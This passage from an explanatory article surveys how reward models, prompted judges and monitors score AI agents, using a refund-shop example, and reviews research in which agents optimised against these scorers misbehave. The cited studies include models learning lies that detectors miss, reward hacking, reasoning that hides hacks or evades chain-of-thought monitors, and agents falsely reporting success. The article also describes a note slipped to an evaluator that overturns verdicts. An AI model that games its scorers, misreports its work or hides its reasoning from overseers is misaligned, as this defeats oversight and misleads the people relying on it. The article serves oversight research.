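The formula follows from ranking each output by u, the share of the agent's possible outputs that score below it. The best of n candidates ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Selection therefore multiplies the likelihood of an output at rank u by the derivative of uⁿ, which is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of this multiplier is log n + (n − 1) log u. For the winner, log u averages −1/n, so the logarithm of the multiplier averages log n − (n − 1)/n.

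This derivation assumes that candidates never tie or repeat. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the result is only an upper bound, though researchers had often quoted it as exact. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At most, selection makes the model choose the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so unlikely that the n candidates almost never repeat. This is true of long written replies, but a choice between paying and refusing a refund is closer to the counterexample.

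The multiplier never exceeds n, so choosing the best of 100 can make any behaviour at most 100 times as common. If the agent sends money to the wrong account in one run in a million, selection can't raise that rate above one in 10,000, however wrong the scores are. Training the agent on the scores has no such built-in cap.

### Goodhart's law

This problem is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it to control something. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the law from the economist Charles Goodhart's remark about monetary policy to the version Marilyn Strathern popularised, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

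*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The best-of-100 calculation is an example of *regressional* Goodhart, in which selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. The paper treats this form as unavoidable for any inexact measure. When the errors are independent and normal, it makes selection less useful but never makes further selection harmful.

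In *extremal* Goodhart, selection reaches cases where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Politer refund conversations may generally be better, but the top-scoring draft out of 1,000 could be three paragraphs of apology with no refund. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, likens this to extrapolating beyond the data. The change can be abrupt, which makes it harder to anticipate than ordinary error. Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall while scores kept rising, so independent, normally distributed errors can't be the whole explanation.

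*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone changes the measure without changing what it was supposed to indicate. Satisfied customers often write "thanks", and a reward model may learn to score those conversations highly. If the shop tells its agent to ask for a thank-you, more conversations will contain the word, but customers won't be any happier.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves someone with different goals. A fraudster could learn which phrases make a conversation score well and use them in every claim. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the other party's choices are unrelated to its goal across all cases but related to it among the cases that pass the threshold. So the fraudster's phrases could look harmless across all conversations and still be common among the bad refunds that get through. Manheim and Garrabrant also include incentives that backfire in this category, as in the possibly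 untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. An agent that the shop trains on these scores has a similar incentive.

### When rare, enormous errors erase the gain

The best-of-100 calculation assumed normally distributed errors, which are very rarely extreme. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than exponentially as the value grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that heavy-tailed errors can erase all the benefit of selection.

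One of their models resembles a gate with retries, in which an agent produces runs at random until one scores above a threshold. Suppose quality has no upper limit and is independent of the error in the score. If the error is light-tailed enough, the average quality of the runs that pass rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, average quality eventually falls back to that of an unselected run, because a very high score almost always comes from an enormous error, and a mediocre run is about as likely as a good one to receive such an error.

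The gain from picking the highest-scoring candidate can vanish as the number of candidates grows. Suppose a scorer measures quality perfectly except in one run out of 1,000, where a quirk in the text adds a huge amount to the score. These amounts vary so widely that the candidate with the largest one always wins, whatever its quality. The best of 10 candidates then has an average quality of 1.5, and the best of 100 has 2.3. With 1,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the quirk, and average quality drops to 1.2. With 10,000, it is practically 0. A team that tried only 10 or 100 candidates would see steady improvement and no sign of the later drop.

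El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law *weak* when too much optimisation is useless and *strong* when it does harm. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which one occurs. Kwa and colleagues' retry model can produce only the weak kind. As long as errors are independent of quality, a better run is at least as likely to pass as a worse one, so the average quality of the runs that pass can't be lower than the average for all runs.

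Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. In their example, quality is normally distributed and the scorer is exact except on middling runs, those within one standard deviation of the average. Its errors on those runs are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Even so, nearly all the highest scores go to middling runs that the scorer has overrated. Kwa and colleagues say that average quality falls to 0 as the threshold rises. The limit is actually 1, the top of the middling range, because a better middling run needs a smaller error to pass. Their conclusion still holds, since stricter selection stops producing better runs.

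One study tested whether two open reward models produce heavy-tailed scores. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normal scores to 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, which suggests light-tailed errors. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A search for text with extreme scores found only modest ones, but it covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. These were small models scoring short texts, so the results are weak evidence about a large reward model that scores long agent runs.

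Limiting the score to a fixed range prevents any single error in it from becoming enormous. But Kwa and colleagues warn that the limit can cause new mistakes where the real stakes are heavy-tailed, as in share trading. For example, a shop that capped its scores might treat a wrong refund of $50,000 the same as a wrong refund of $54.

### Rare faults and false alarms

A good scorer can still produce mostly false alarms if the fault is rare. Suppose the shop handles 100,000 sessions a month, of which 100 are bad. The scorer has a recall of 70%, so it flags 70 of the bad sessions and misses 30. It also flags 5% of the good sessions by mistake, and 5% of 99,900 is 4,995. Staff receive 5,065 flags, and only 1.4% of them are correct. With b as the base rate, the general formula is

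precision = b × recall / (b × recall + (1 − b) × false-alarm rate)

The scorer still helps, because about one in 72 flagged sessions is bad, compared with one in 1,000 sessions picked at random. But at five minutes per session, staff need about 420 hours a month to read the flagged ones.

Even if the scorer caught all 100 bad sessions, precision would rise only to 2.0%. For half the flags to be correct at the original recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.07%.

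Testing on balanced data hides the problem, because the same scorer would have a precision of 93% on a test set where half the sessions are bad. Recall and the false-alarm rate carry over better from a test to live use, but only if the good and bad sessions in the test resemble the real ones. The term "false-positive rate" can also mislead. Rho and Lee count an acceptable response as the positive case, so their false-positive rate is the share of bad responses that get through, which would be 30% here.

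A gate that checks every action raises more false alarms than one that checks each session once. If a session has ten actions and the gate wrongly stops 5% of good actions, it will interrupt about 40% of good sessions, assuming its mistakes are independent. Mistakes within a session probably cluster, since the same odd phrase may cause an error at each check, so the true figure would be lower.

### What a second review changes

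The shop could have a prompted judge review the 5,065 flagged sessions before staff see them. Suppose the judge correctly marks 90% of bad sessions as bad and wrongly marks 5% of good ones as bad. It would keep 63 of the 70 correct flags and about 250 of the 4,995 false ones. Staff would receive 313 flags, 20% of them correct, and could read them in about 26 hours.

Making the scorer stricter, so that it flags only the most extreme scores, could also reach 20% precision, but it would catch far fewer bad sessions. If the scores of good and bad sessions follow normal distributions with the same spread, recall would fall to about 14%, compared with 63% with the judge. However, the judge doesn't review the 30 bad sessions that the scorer missed.

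These figures assume that the scorer and the judge make independent mistakes, meaning that the judge is no more likely to be wrong about a good session when the scorer was wrong about it. In practice, their mistakes may share a cause. If customers confirm refunds by clicking a button and the click never enters the transcript, a confirmed refund will look unconfirmed to both. If developers built both from the same language model, they may also have the same biases.

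Suppose the judge upholds 40% of the scorer's false alarms instead of 5%:

| Check | Bad sessions flagged | Good sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer alone | 70 | 4,995 | 1.4% |
| Scorer, then a judge with independent errors | 63 | 250 | 20% |
| Scorer, then a judge with shared errors | 63 | 1,998 | 3.1% |

The judge could fail to recognize many of the scorer's false alarms and still have a 5% false-alarm rate across all good sessions, because the scorer wrongly flags only a small share of those sessions. If the shop tested the judge on randomly chosen sessions, it would therefore estimate a precision of 20% when the real figure was 3.1%. To avoid this, the shop should test the judge on sessions the scorer has flagged, and give it information the scorer lacks, such as the record of button clicks.

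A human reviewer's errors may also depend on the scorer. A reviewer who reads the scorer's flags directly will see about 71 false alarms for every real fault, and may start dismissing flags without reading closely. Mixing in some known bad sessions would show whether this is happening.

Repeated attempts also weaken a check. If a gate catches 70% of fraudulent claims, a fraudster who rewords a rejected claim and tries again has a 30% chance of getting through each time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66% after three tries and 97% after ten. Rewording may help less if the gate reliably detects that kind of fraud, but a fraudster who finds a wording it misses can reuse that wording. The shop can make this harder by sending a customer's case to staff after two rejected claims, even if the third gets a good score.

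## Benchmarks that compare automatic scores with human judgement

The 70% recall and 5% false-alarm rate in the shop's calculations were assumptions. Researchers build benchmarks to measure a scorer's actual rates. They record agents at work, ask people to label the runs, have the scorer judge the same runs, and count how often it agrees with the people. Two people usually label some of the same runs, because the quality of the labels limits what the comparison can show. If two experts disagree about one run in ten, a scorer that disagrees with the labels equally often may be no worse than either expert.

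People can label each run as good or bad, or pick the better of two runs. A label on a single run is closer to what a continuous check has to produce.

Most of these benchmarks treat a successful run, not a bad one, as the positive case, so precision is the share of runs passed by the scorer that really succeeded. If precision is 70%, then 30 of every 100 runs the scorer passed were failures.

### Web agents and their side effects

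*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents. Four language models attempted 351 tasks, such as shopping, posting on a forum and updating records in office software. Six experts judged whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects, and whether it repeated itself without making progress. A second annotator labelled GPT-4o's runs on WebArena, one of the five task sets, and agreed with the first annotator about success 89.3% of the time.

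Of the 12 prompted judges in the test, GPT-4o with a text outline of the final web page had the highest overall precision on success, at 69.8%. The task sets' own rules had a precision of 83.8%, but they marked only 55.9% of the successful runs as successful, compared with 83.1% for the GPT-4o judge. One rule required the exact words "Acadia National Park", so it rejected an agent's correct answer written as a full sentence.

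The judges often accepted the agent's own account. In one run, the agent failed to apply a search filter but wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent found it, put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge described a completed purchase.

These mistakes can change which agent looks better. The experts judged that GPT-4o completed 42.3% of the WebArena tasks and Qwen2.5-VL completed 33.3%. The official rules ranked Qwen2.5-VL higher, which Lù and colleagues cite as a flaw in the rules. But the GPT-4o judge also ranked Qwen2.5-VL higher, estimating its success rate at 52.6%, compared with 50.0% for GPT-4o.

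For a continuous check, detecting side effects matters more than confirming success. A customer whose refund never arrives will probably complain. But if the agent pays the refund and also cancels the customer's other order, the task has succeeded, and the cancellation may go unnoticed until the order fails to arrive.

Lù and colleagues tried different inputs for one small judge, GPT-4o mini, and its precision on side effects ranged from 6.5% to 7.2%. This means that about 93 of every 100 runs it flagged for side effects had none. The rarity of side effects explains only part of this. The paper's recall figures imply that about 72 of the 1,106 test runs (6.5%) had side effects, so flagging runs at random would have given nearly the same precision. When the judge received the text outline of the page, it found 71% of the side effects but flagged about 64% of all runs.

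Newer judges are good at judging whether an agent succeeded, at least for phone agents. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 runs by agents that operate a phone. The best judge in the main comparison, which used Gemini 3 Flash with a simple prompt and 48 screenshots from the run, agreed with the final labels 90.9% of the time. The students had agreed with each other 88.4% of the time before they discussed their differences, so this benchmark may have little room left to show further progress. Lù and colleagues' judge reached 89.3% with Gemini 3 Flash. That judge also answers a question about side effects, but the comparison used only its answer about success, so the results don't show whether newer judges have become better at spotting side effects.

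Both studies found that extra input can make a judge worse. GPT-4o mini had lower precision in identifying success when given a screenshot and a text outline than when given the screenshot alone. In the phone test, GPT-5-mini was right 91.2% of the time with 16 screenshots and 86.6% with 192 screenshots at a much lower resolution.

### Plan-RewardBench: choosing between two similar runs

Benchmarks of prompted judges provide little information about reward models trained on comparisons. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds of scorer on the same material. Its benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, contains 1,171 pairs of agent runs. Both runs in a pair have the same request and tools, and the scorer must pick the better one, so guessing would be right half the time.

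| Task family | Pairs | Typical faults in the worse run | Human agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety refusal | 51 | Helps with a harmful request, or refuses too late | 0.86 |
| Tools irrelevant or unavailable | 275 | Claims to have used a tool, or calls one needlessly | 0.81 |
| Complex planning | 484 | Invents results, repeats calls, ignores a changed request | 0.71 |
| Error recovery | 361 | Repeats a failed call unchanged, or gives up early | 0.75 |

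The researchers wanted *hard negatives*, which are bad runs that a scorer can't spot from their length or formatting. About 70% of the runs in the benchmark are ordinary attempts by various models, with whatever mistakes the models made. In others, software followed a fixed rule to insert a fault, such as a dropped user condition or a wrong budget. The researchers also had a language model make a small change to the agent's messages in some of the best runs, leaving the tool calls and their results unchanged. In the refund shop, this might produce a run that correctly refunds $54 but tells the customer to expect $45.

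To decide which run was better, a panel of language models drawn from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro rated each run from 1 to 5. The researchers discarded runs that remained ambiguous after a further review. They then paired strong runs with weaker ones, and kept a pair only if a language model comparing the two directly also ranked the stronger run higher.

Two people independently judged 291 of the pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects their agreement for chance:

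kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If chance agreement is 50%, a kappa of 0.71 corresponds to agreement on about 86% of pairs and 0.86 to about 93%. These figures show that people can apply the criteria consistently, but they measure only how often the two people agreed with each other, not how often they agreed with the panel.

The best scorers were right about 70% of the time, well below the rate at which people agreed with each other. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, and the average covers all seven parts of the benchmark.

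| Scorer | Type | Average | Hard multi-turn planning | Error recovery | Safety refusal | Tool irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Number-only reward model | 69.2 | 65.0 | 69.8 | 58.5 | 66.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | Number-only reward model | 66.5 | 61.4 | 75.4 | 56.9 | 65.5 |
| RRM-32B | Critique-writing reward model | 66.5 | 62.1 | 67.2 | 60.3 | 61.2 |
| Qwen-Plus | Prompted judge | 70.0 | 68.8 | 73.8 | 55.9 | 63.7 |
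| Gemini 3 Flash | Prompted judge | 69.1 | 47.5 | 67.3 | 78.4 | 75.6 |
| GPT-5 | Prompted judge | 68.5 | 45.8 | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.7 |

The best scorers of each type have similar averages, but their strengths differ. A small model that outputs only a number was the most accurate on error recovery, perhaps because a tool's error message is an obvious clue. GPT-5 was the most accurate on refusals but did no better than guessing on the hardest planning pairs. A company that chose a scorer by its average could easily get one that is weak on the faults it cares about. Most of these judges date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

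On safety refusals, none of the six number-only models was clearly better than chance. With 51 pairs, random guessing will often give an accuracy between 36% and 64%, and all six models scored within that range. Length may have contributed to this result, because the worse runs in this family average 2,233 tokens and the better ones 1,219, while lengths in the other families are closely matched.

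The panel may also have favoured scorers similar to its own models. GPT-5 scored highest on refusals and Gemini 3 Flash on tool irrelevance, and the panel's models come from the same two developers. Both scorers did poorly on hard planning, which suggests that any such advantage was limited.

In Wang, Hu and colleagues' analysis, some judges preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls to one that simply answered the question. When a user changed a request halfway through, weaker judges often rewarded the agent for completing the original one. A shop's refund agent could therefore score well for paying a refund after the customer had decided to exchange the item. Judges also gave agents credit for repeating a failed call without changing anything. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes similar biases in judges that compare trajectories, including a preference for the longer run and a failure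 to notice wrong values in a tool call.

Plan-RewardBench scores carry over to one practical task, choosing the best of several attempts. Wang, Hu and colleagues had an agent make four attempts at each problem in a separate tool-use test, and a scorer chose one. Choosing at random scored 49.3, and always choosing the best attempt would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus reached 55.1, about half of the possible gain over random choice, and the small Skywork reward model reached 52.1, about a quarter.

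### Long trajectories

Accuracy falls on long trajectories, but which scorers lose the most accuracy depends on how one measures length. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply beyond 32,000, where several scorers did worse than chance. Accuracy dropped most steeply for prompted judges, probably because they process both runs together, while a reward model that outputs only a number processes each run separately.

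Counting turns gives a different picture:

| Turns | Prompted judges | Number-only reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

Here the judges stay accurate on the longest runs, while the reward models fall almost to chance. The drop beyond 32,000 tokens is probably based on few pairs, since the longest run in the benchmark has 29,622 tokens and even the longest group averages about 6,500 per run. A judge that checks a live agent also reads only one run, so it would not have the added difficulty of comparing two. For a company that wants to use a reward model, the last row of the table is more worrying.

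*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) found a similar weakness in *decision models*, which answer fixed questions with a probability rather than text. These models are fast and cheap enough to check every conversation, but on long inputs even the best of them scored 10 to 12 percentage points below GPT-5.6.

### Computer use and single steps

*CUARewardBench* (2025), by Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, tests how well scorers judge agents that operate desktop software. People labelled 272 complete runs and 346 individual steps. They counted a run as a failure if it left unwanted changes that someone would have to fix, so the main label covers some side effects. The scorers were vision-language models, which read screenshots as well as text. Nearly all were prompted, without special training as reward models.

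The strongest single scorer, GLM-4.5V, had an 82.9% precision on success with a strict prompt that also had it look for redundant steps and the first error. A more lenient prompt asked only whether the task had succeeded. For a check, the more useful figures concern the failures:

| Method | Failed runs caught | Failure verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V, lenient prompt | 70.7% | 90.4% |
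| GLM-4.5V, strict prompt | 83.5% | 77.6% |
| Three scorers, unanimous verdicts only | 63.2% | 93.3% |

The strict prompt catches more failures but raises more false alarms, much as a stricter threshold would. The unanimous method uses GLM-4.5V under both prompts and a second model, and gives a verdict only when all three judgements agree. Its precision on success was 89.8%, but it recognised only 56.8% of successful runs. Judging from the published percentages, it gave no verdict on about 35% of runs, which the shop would have to send to staff or let through unchecked.

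Scorers were less reliable on single steps, where GLM-4.5V's best accuracy was 67.9%. The labellers had deliberately chosen hard cases, including bad steps that looked reasonable. GLM-4.5V caught 67.7% of the bad steps when given the whole run, but only 44.5% when given a different prompt and the record up to the step in question. The second setup is closer to that of a gate, which has to judge a step without seeing what comes later. The unanimous method gave no verdict on more than half of the steps.

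The scorer sometimes couldn't see the evidence it needed. In one task, the agent compressed an image to under 600 KB, but the screenshots didn't show the file's size. A scorer with access to the file could have checked the size directly, just as a refund check can look up the payment in the shop's records.

### Judges that give credit for failed work

Over-crediting means passing a failed run because the agent describes it as a success. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) studies it in τ-bench, the customer-service test, and in a shopping test. In one run, the booking tool returned an error because the payment amount didn't add up, but the agent told the customer the flight was booked. A judge with general instructions passed the run with high confidence.

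Quinn and colleagues tried to reduce such mistakes by improving the judge's instructions. They showed a language model the runs the judge had got wrong, with the true outcomes, and had it revise the instructions repeatedly. The final version listed five criteria, such as whether the agent had verified the order and whether its tool calls had worked. The judge, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, stayed the same.

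They then tested it on 62 new τ-bench runs, of which 10 had succeeded and 52 had failed. The judge passed 9 of the failed runs with the general instructions and 6 with the new ones. This is a reduction of one third, although the abstract describes it as over-crediting "roughly half as often", and a difference of three runs could easily be due to chance. In the shopping test, the number passed fell from 23 to 22 of the 47 failed runs.

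The new instructions may have made the judge stricter without making it more accurate. It passed eight τ-bench runs, only two of which had succeeded. Eight runs picked at random from the 62 would include about seven failures and one success. The judge's numerical scores also ranked successful runs no higher than failed ones.

Quinn and colleagues argue that a false pass is worse than a false rejection, because a rejected run only has to be retried. This may be true when a developer is testing an agent. But when the judge is used as a gate, a false rejection holds up a legitimate customer, and this judge rejected eight of the ten successful runs. Their labels also come from τ-bench's database check, which misses unconfirmed refunds, so a judge that correctly rejected one would be marked wrong.

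Stronger judges don't all err in this direction. When Wang, Gu and colleagues examined the phone runs that nearly every method got wrong, they found that one underlying model tended to pass failed runs and another tended to reject successful ones. A team should therefore measure how often its chosen judge makes each error.

### What single-response tests leave out

RewardBench 2, released in 2025, is one of the standard tests for reward models. In its main format, the scorer sees a request and four responses and must pick the best, so guessing would score 25%. Current scorers do well on it. On a sample of 300 items, Subramanian reports 88.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, 87.8% for GPT-5.6 with extended reasoning and 87.0% for the best decision model.

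A high score on RewardBench 2 is little evidence that a reward model can judge an agent. As Wang, Hu and colleagues point out in their comparison of benchmarks, RewardBench 2 covers safety but has no multi-turn conversations, tool calls, tool results, planning or recovery from errors. The message "I've refunded your $54" may be the best of four replies, but it is false if the refund tool returned an error, which a scorer can't tell from the reply alone.

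### From a benchmark score to a threshold

Roughly half of the runs in the phone and desktop benchmarks are failures, which makes testing efficient but doesn't show how well a scorer would work when failures are rare. With the strict prompt, GLM-4.5V's failure verdicts were right 77.6% of the time. If only one run in 1,000 failed and the model's error rates stayed the same, fewer than 1% of its failure verdicts would be right. The benchmarks also leave out some cases that a live check has to handle. The Youtu-Agent Team excluded tasks that almost every agent or no agent completed, and Wang, Hu and colleagues discarded runs that their panel couldn't settle.

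Choosing between two runs also avoids the threshold problem of the bottle and blender refunds, which a check has to solve. Plan-RewardBench's scores are still low because many of its pairs are so close. Wang, Hu and colleagues suspect that judges would be less reliable when scoring one run alone, but they didn't test this. The best decision models in Subramanian's tests gave well-calibrated probabilities, but these were for choices between two responses. None of these benchmarks sets a threshold on a preference-trained reward model's score for a single agent run, which the refund shop would need to do.

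The shop also has to consider people who write text to influence the scorer. Subramanian tested this by adding a note addressed to the evaluator to the worse of two responses. The note overturned fewer than 5% of correct verdicts for five of the 14 decision models, and between 16.7% and 49.0% for the other nine. It changed only 0.4% to 2.3% of correct verdicts by the large generative judges, but 77.3% of those by a small one. One of the most vulnerable decision models was also among the most accurate at choosing responses, so a shop that compared scorers only by accuracy could pick one that customers can sway by adding a sentence.

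## Experiments in which agents are pushed towards higher scores

The benchmarks test scorers on runs that were not optimised for the scorer. Once the refund shop starts acting on the scores, the agent's behaviour may shift towards whatever scores well, and the recall and false-alarm rate the shop measured earlier may no longer hold.

Developers can push agents towards higher scores with or without training. Training changes the agent's weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour, so the effect carries over into every later conversation. Other methods don't change the weights. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward-based methods, lists three: picking the best of several outputs, using scores to guide the text as the model writes it, and sending finished output back for correction. A company that never retrains its agent may still be using all three.

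### Over-optimisation curves

To see true quality fall while a score rises, researchers have to measure true quality, and human ratings are too expensive to collect in the numbers needed. In 2022, Gao and colleagues instead used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then either trained a language model to raise a proxy's score or had it produce many responses and kept the one the proxy scored highest. All the models belonged to the GPT-3 family, and the language models answered single prompts.

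At first the proxy score and the gold score rose together. Later the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each method, where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model:

best of n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and β sets how soon the improvement gives way to decline. Both depend on the proxy. For the best of n, the peak comes at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

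| Candidates | Divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Quality peaks at around 150 candidates here, whereas in the simple model with normal errors it kept improving as candidates were added. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates and only then tried 60,000, so the formula successfully predicted the results at 60,000 rather than being chosen to fit them.

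Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A few hundred reviewed conversations may therefore be too few for a shop to train on, though a shop today would start from a much better model. A larger language model gained less from the proxy's guidance, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same as the smaller model's.

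Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In these experiments the penalty did no more than stopping training early would have, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model than selection does for the same gain, so developers can't use that distance to judge which of the two methods has put more pressure on the score.

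The shop would see only the proxy's score, which rises throughout. The experiment also can't reveal every kind of failure, because the gold standard was itself a reward model. If both models gave too high a score to a confident tone, for example, the gold score would rise along with the proxy's.

### Training with the help of a lie detector

A refund agent may tell a customer that the money is on its way when the payment failed, and a shop that can detect such statements will be tempted to train the agent not to make them. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this kind of training in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question, and enough context to tell them apart.

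Cundy and Gleave's lie detector was an activation probe. They used it to help label the training data, not to score the model during training. A careful labeller reviewed the answers that the probe flagged, and a cheaper labeller, who preferred missed lies to the truth, reviewed the rest. Cundy and Gleave simulated both labellers by giving a missed lie a value of 2, the truth 1 and a caught lie −1, and converting these values into choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. The simulated labeller then chooses a missed lie over the truth 73% of the time. By the same formula, a caught lie should be chosen over the truth 12% of the time, although the paper gives about 5%. They trained a reward model on these choices, then used its scores to train a language model with 8 billion parameters.

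The result depended heavily on the probe's recall. When the probe caught less than about 70% of the lies in the data, reinforcement learning produced models that lied in over 85% of their answers, and the probe missed nearly all of those lies. When the probe caught 95% of the lies in the data, one trained model lied in 8% of its answers.

Training strengthened the particular lies that the probe missed, so the probe's 70% recall on the original data was a poor guide to how well it would catch the trained model's lies. If the probe had caught lies at random, 70% would have been enough to make lying worth less than telling the truth. The average lie would have been worth 2 × (1 − recall) − recall, or 2 − 3 × recall, which drops below the value of the truth once recall passes one third. At 70% recall, that is −0.1.

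Training directly on the fixed pairs, with the method from *Direct Preference Optimization*, kept deception below 25% at realistic levels of recall. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to the model never trying out its own answers during training, which gives it little chance to learn which lies go undetected. A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model also brought deception down towards zero at about 70% recall, while a weak penalty left about 90% of answers deceptive and undetected. The penalty seems more useful here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments, probably because the starting model was already honest, so staying close to it preserved that honesty.

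One model, trained with a probe that had 57% recall, lied in 93% of its answers. Nearly all of these lies scored below the threshold used in training, but many still scored well above truthful answers, so the probe still carried information about which answers were lies. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but also raised more false alarms.

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with models of up to 405 billion parameters. They set the probe to catch 99% of the lies in the data. After training, 34% of the smallest Llama model's answers were still deceptive and undetected, compared with 14% of the largest model's. The researchers present this as good news because oversight became more effective as the models grew. The result also shows that 99% recall on prepared examples guarantees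 little once a model has trained on the resulting scores.

The probe raised far more false alarms when it was trained on a different dataset. At 90% recall, a probe trained on matching data flagged 0.3% of honest answers from a Llama model, while probes trained on two other datasets flagged 3.7% and 14%. For a Qwen model, the rate rose from 1.9% to between 43% and 67%. At the Llama rates, 100,000 honest refund conversations would produce 300, 3,700 or 14,000 false alarms. A scorer that reads text might avoid many of these, since the context in this dataset always reveals the lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that such a scorer would beat their probe on this dataset.

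### When training affects the written reasoning

Many monitors read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, because a plan to cheat may appear there first. Baker and colleagues (2025) used such a monitor during training to penalise reasoning that revealed a plan to hack the reward. According to Cundy and Gleave, the reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. Fewer alerts would therefore not have been reliable evidence that the hacking had stopped.

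Keeping the reasoning out of the reward may not be a sufficient precaution, judging by Yan and Hewitt's *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). They trained three models on three tasks, once with a reward that matched the request and once with a reward that favoured something else. Simple rules calculated the rewards from the final output alone, so the experiment involved no preference-trained reward model and no penalty on reasoning.

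| Task | What the faulty reward favoured | Hacking with the faulty reward | With the correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Going over the limit | 100% | 0% |
| Compare two equally good responses | Always preferring the one from Gemini | 98% | 0% |
| Write a correct program | Passing some tests but not all | 62% | 14% |

A prompted judge, GPT-5.6-luna, then read each request and the model's reasoning, but not the final output. It decided whether the model was pursuing something other than the stated task, and on average flagged only 18% of the runs with hacking. On the first task, models reasoned about keeping to the word limit and then wrote up to three times that many words. Replacing a weaker judge with this one made little difference, because the reasoning often lacked the information any judge would need. In some of the programming runs, the reasoning had shrunk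 to a few words.

When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the request, so that it no longer directly contradicted the reward, the reasoning was on average no easier to monitor. The exception was a model whose reasoning listed the many topics its answer would cover, from which the judge could predict a long answer.

A word count would have caught every answer over the limit. For refunds, the scorer likewise needs more than the agent's reasoning. An agent may discuss the confirmation rule sensibly just before breaking it, so the scorer also needs the tool calls and the customer's messages.

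Yan and Hewitt also tried to make the reasoning more informative. They had a language model study the runs and their rewards, describe what the reward seemed to favour, and add that description to half the prompts in a new round of training. The judge then caught 85% of the hacking. The models trained on faulty rewards still hacked in 79% of runs, down from 87%, so the method mostly made hacking easier to detect. It also caused more false alarms about correctly trained models, especially on the comparison task.

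Coding agents show a similar gap between reasoning and behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning can bring out reward hacking that a model already knows about from earlier training. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, built on that set-up with four openly available models. They trained the models on documents about the testing software, then rewarded them for passing its tests, which had known flaws. The models learned to pass without solving the problems. Although the training had not rewarded concealment, about 30% of the reasoning that accompanied confirmed hacks in two of the models omitted the hack or made it look legitimate, and close to 100% did in the other two.

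### Accidental grading of reasoning

Developers have also exposed chains of thought to the reward by mistake. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of the language models grading its agents during training could read the agents' reasoning. It found no clear loss of monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict misbehaviour from the reasoning. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research saw a draft, and its *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* sets out the evidence.

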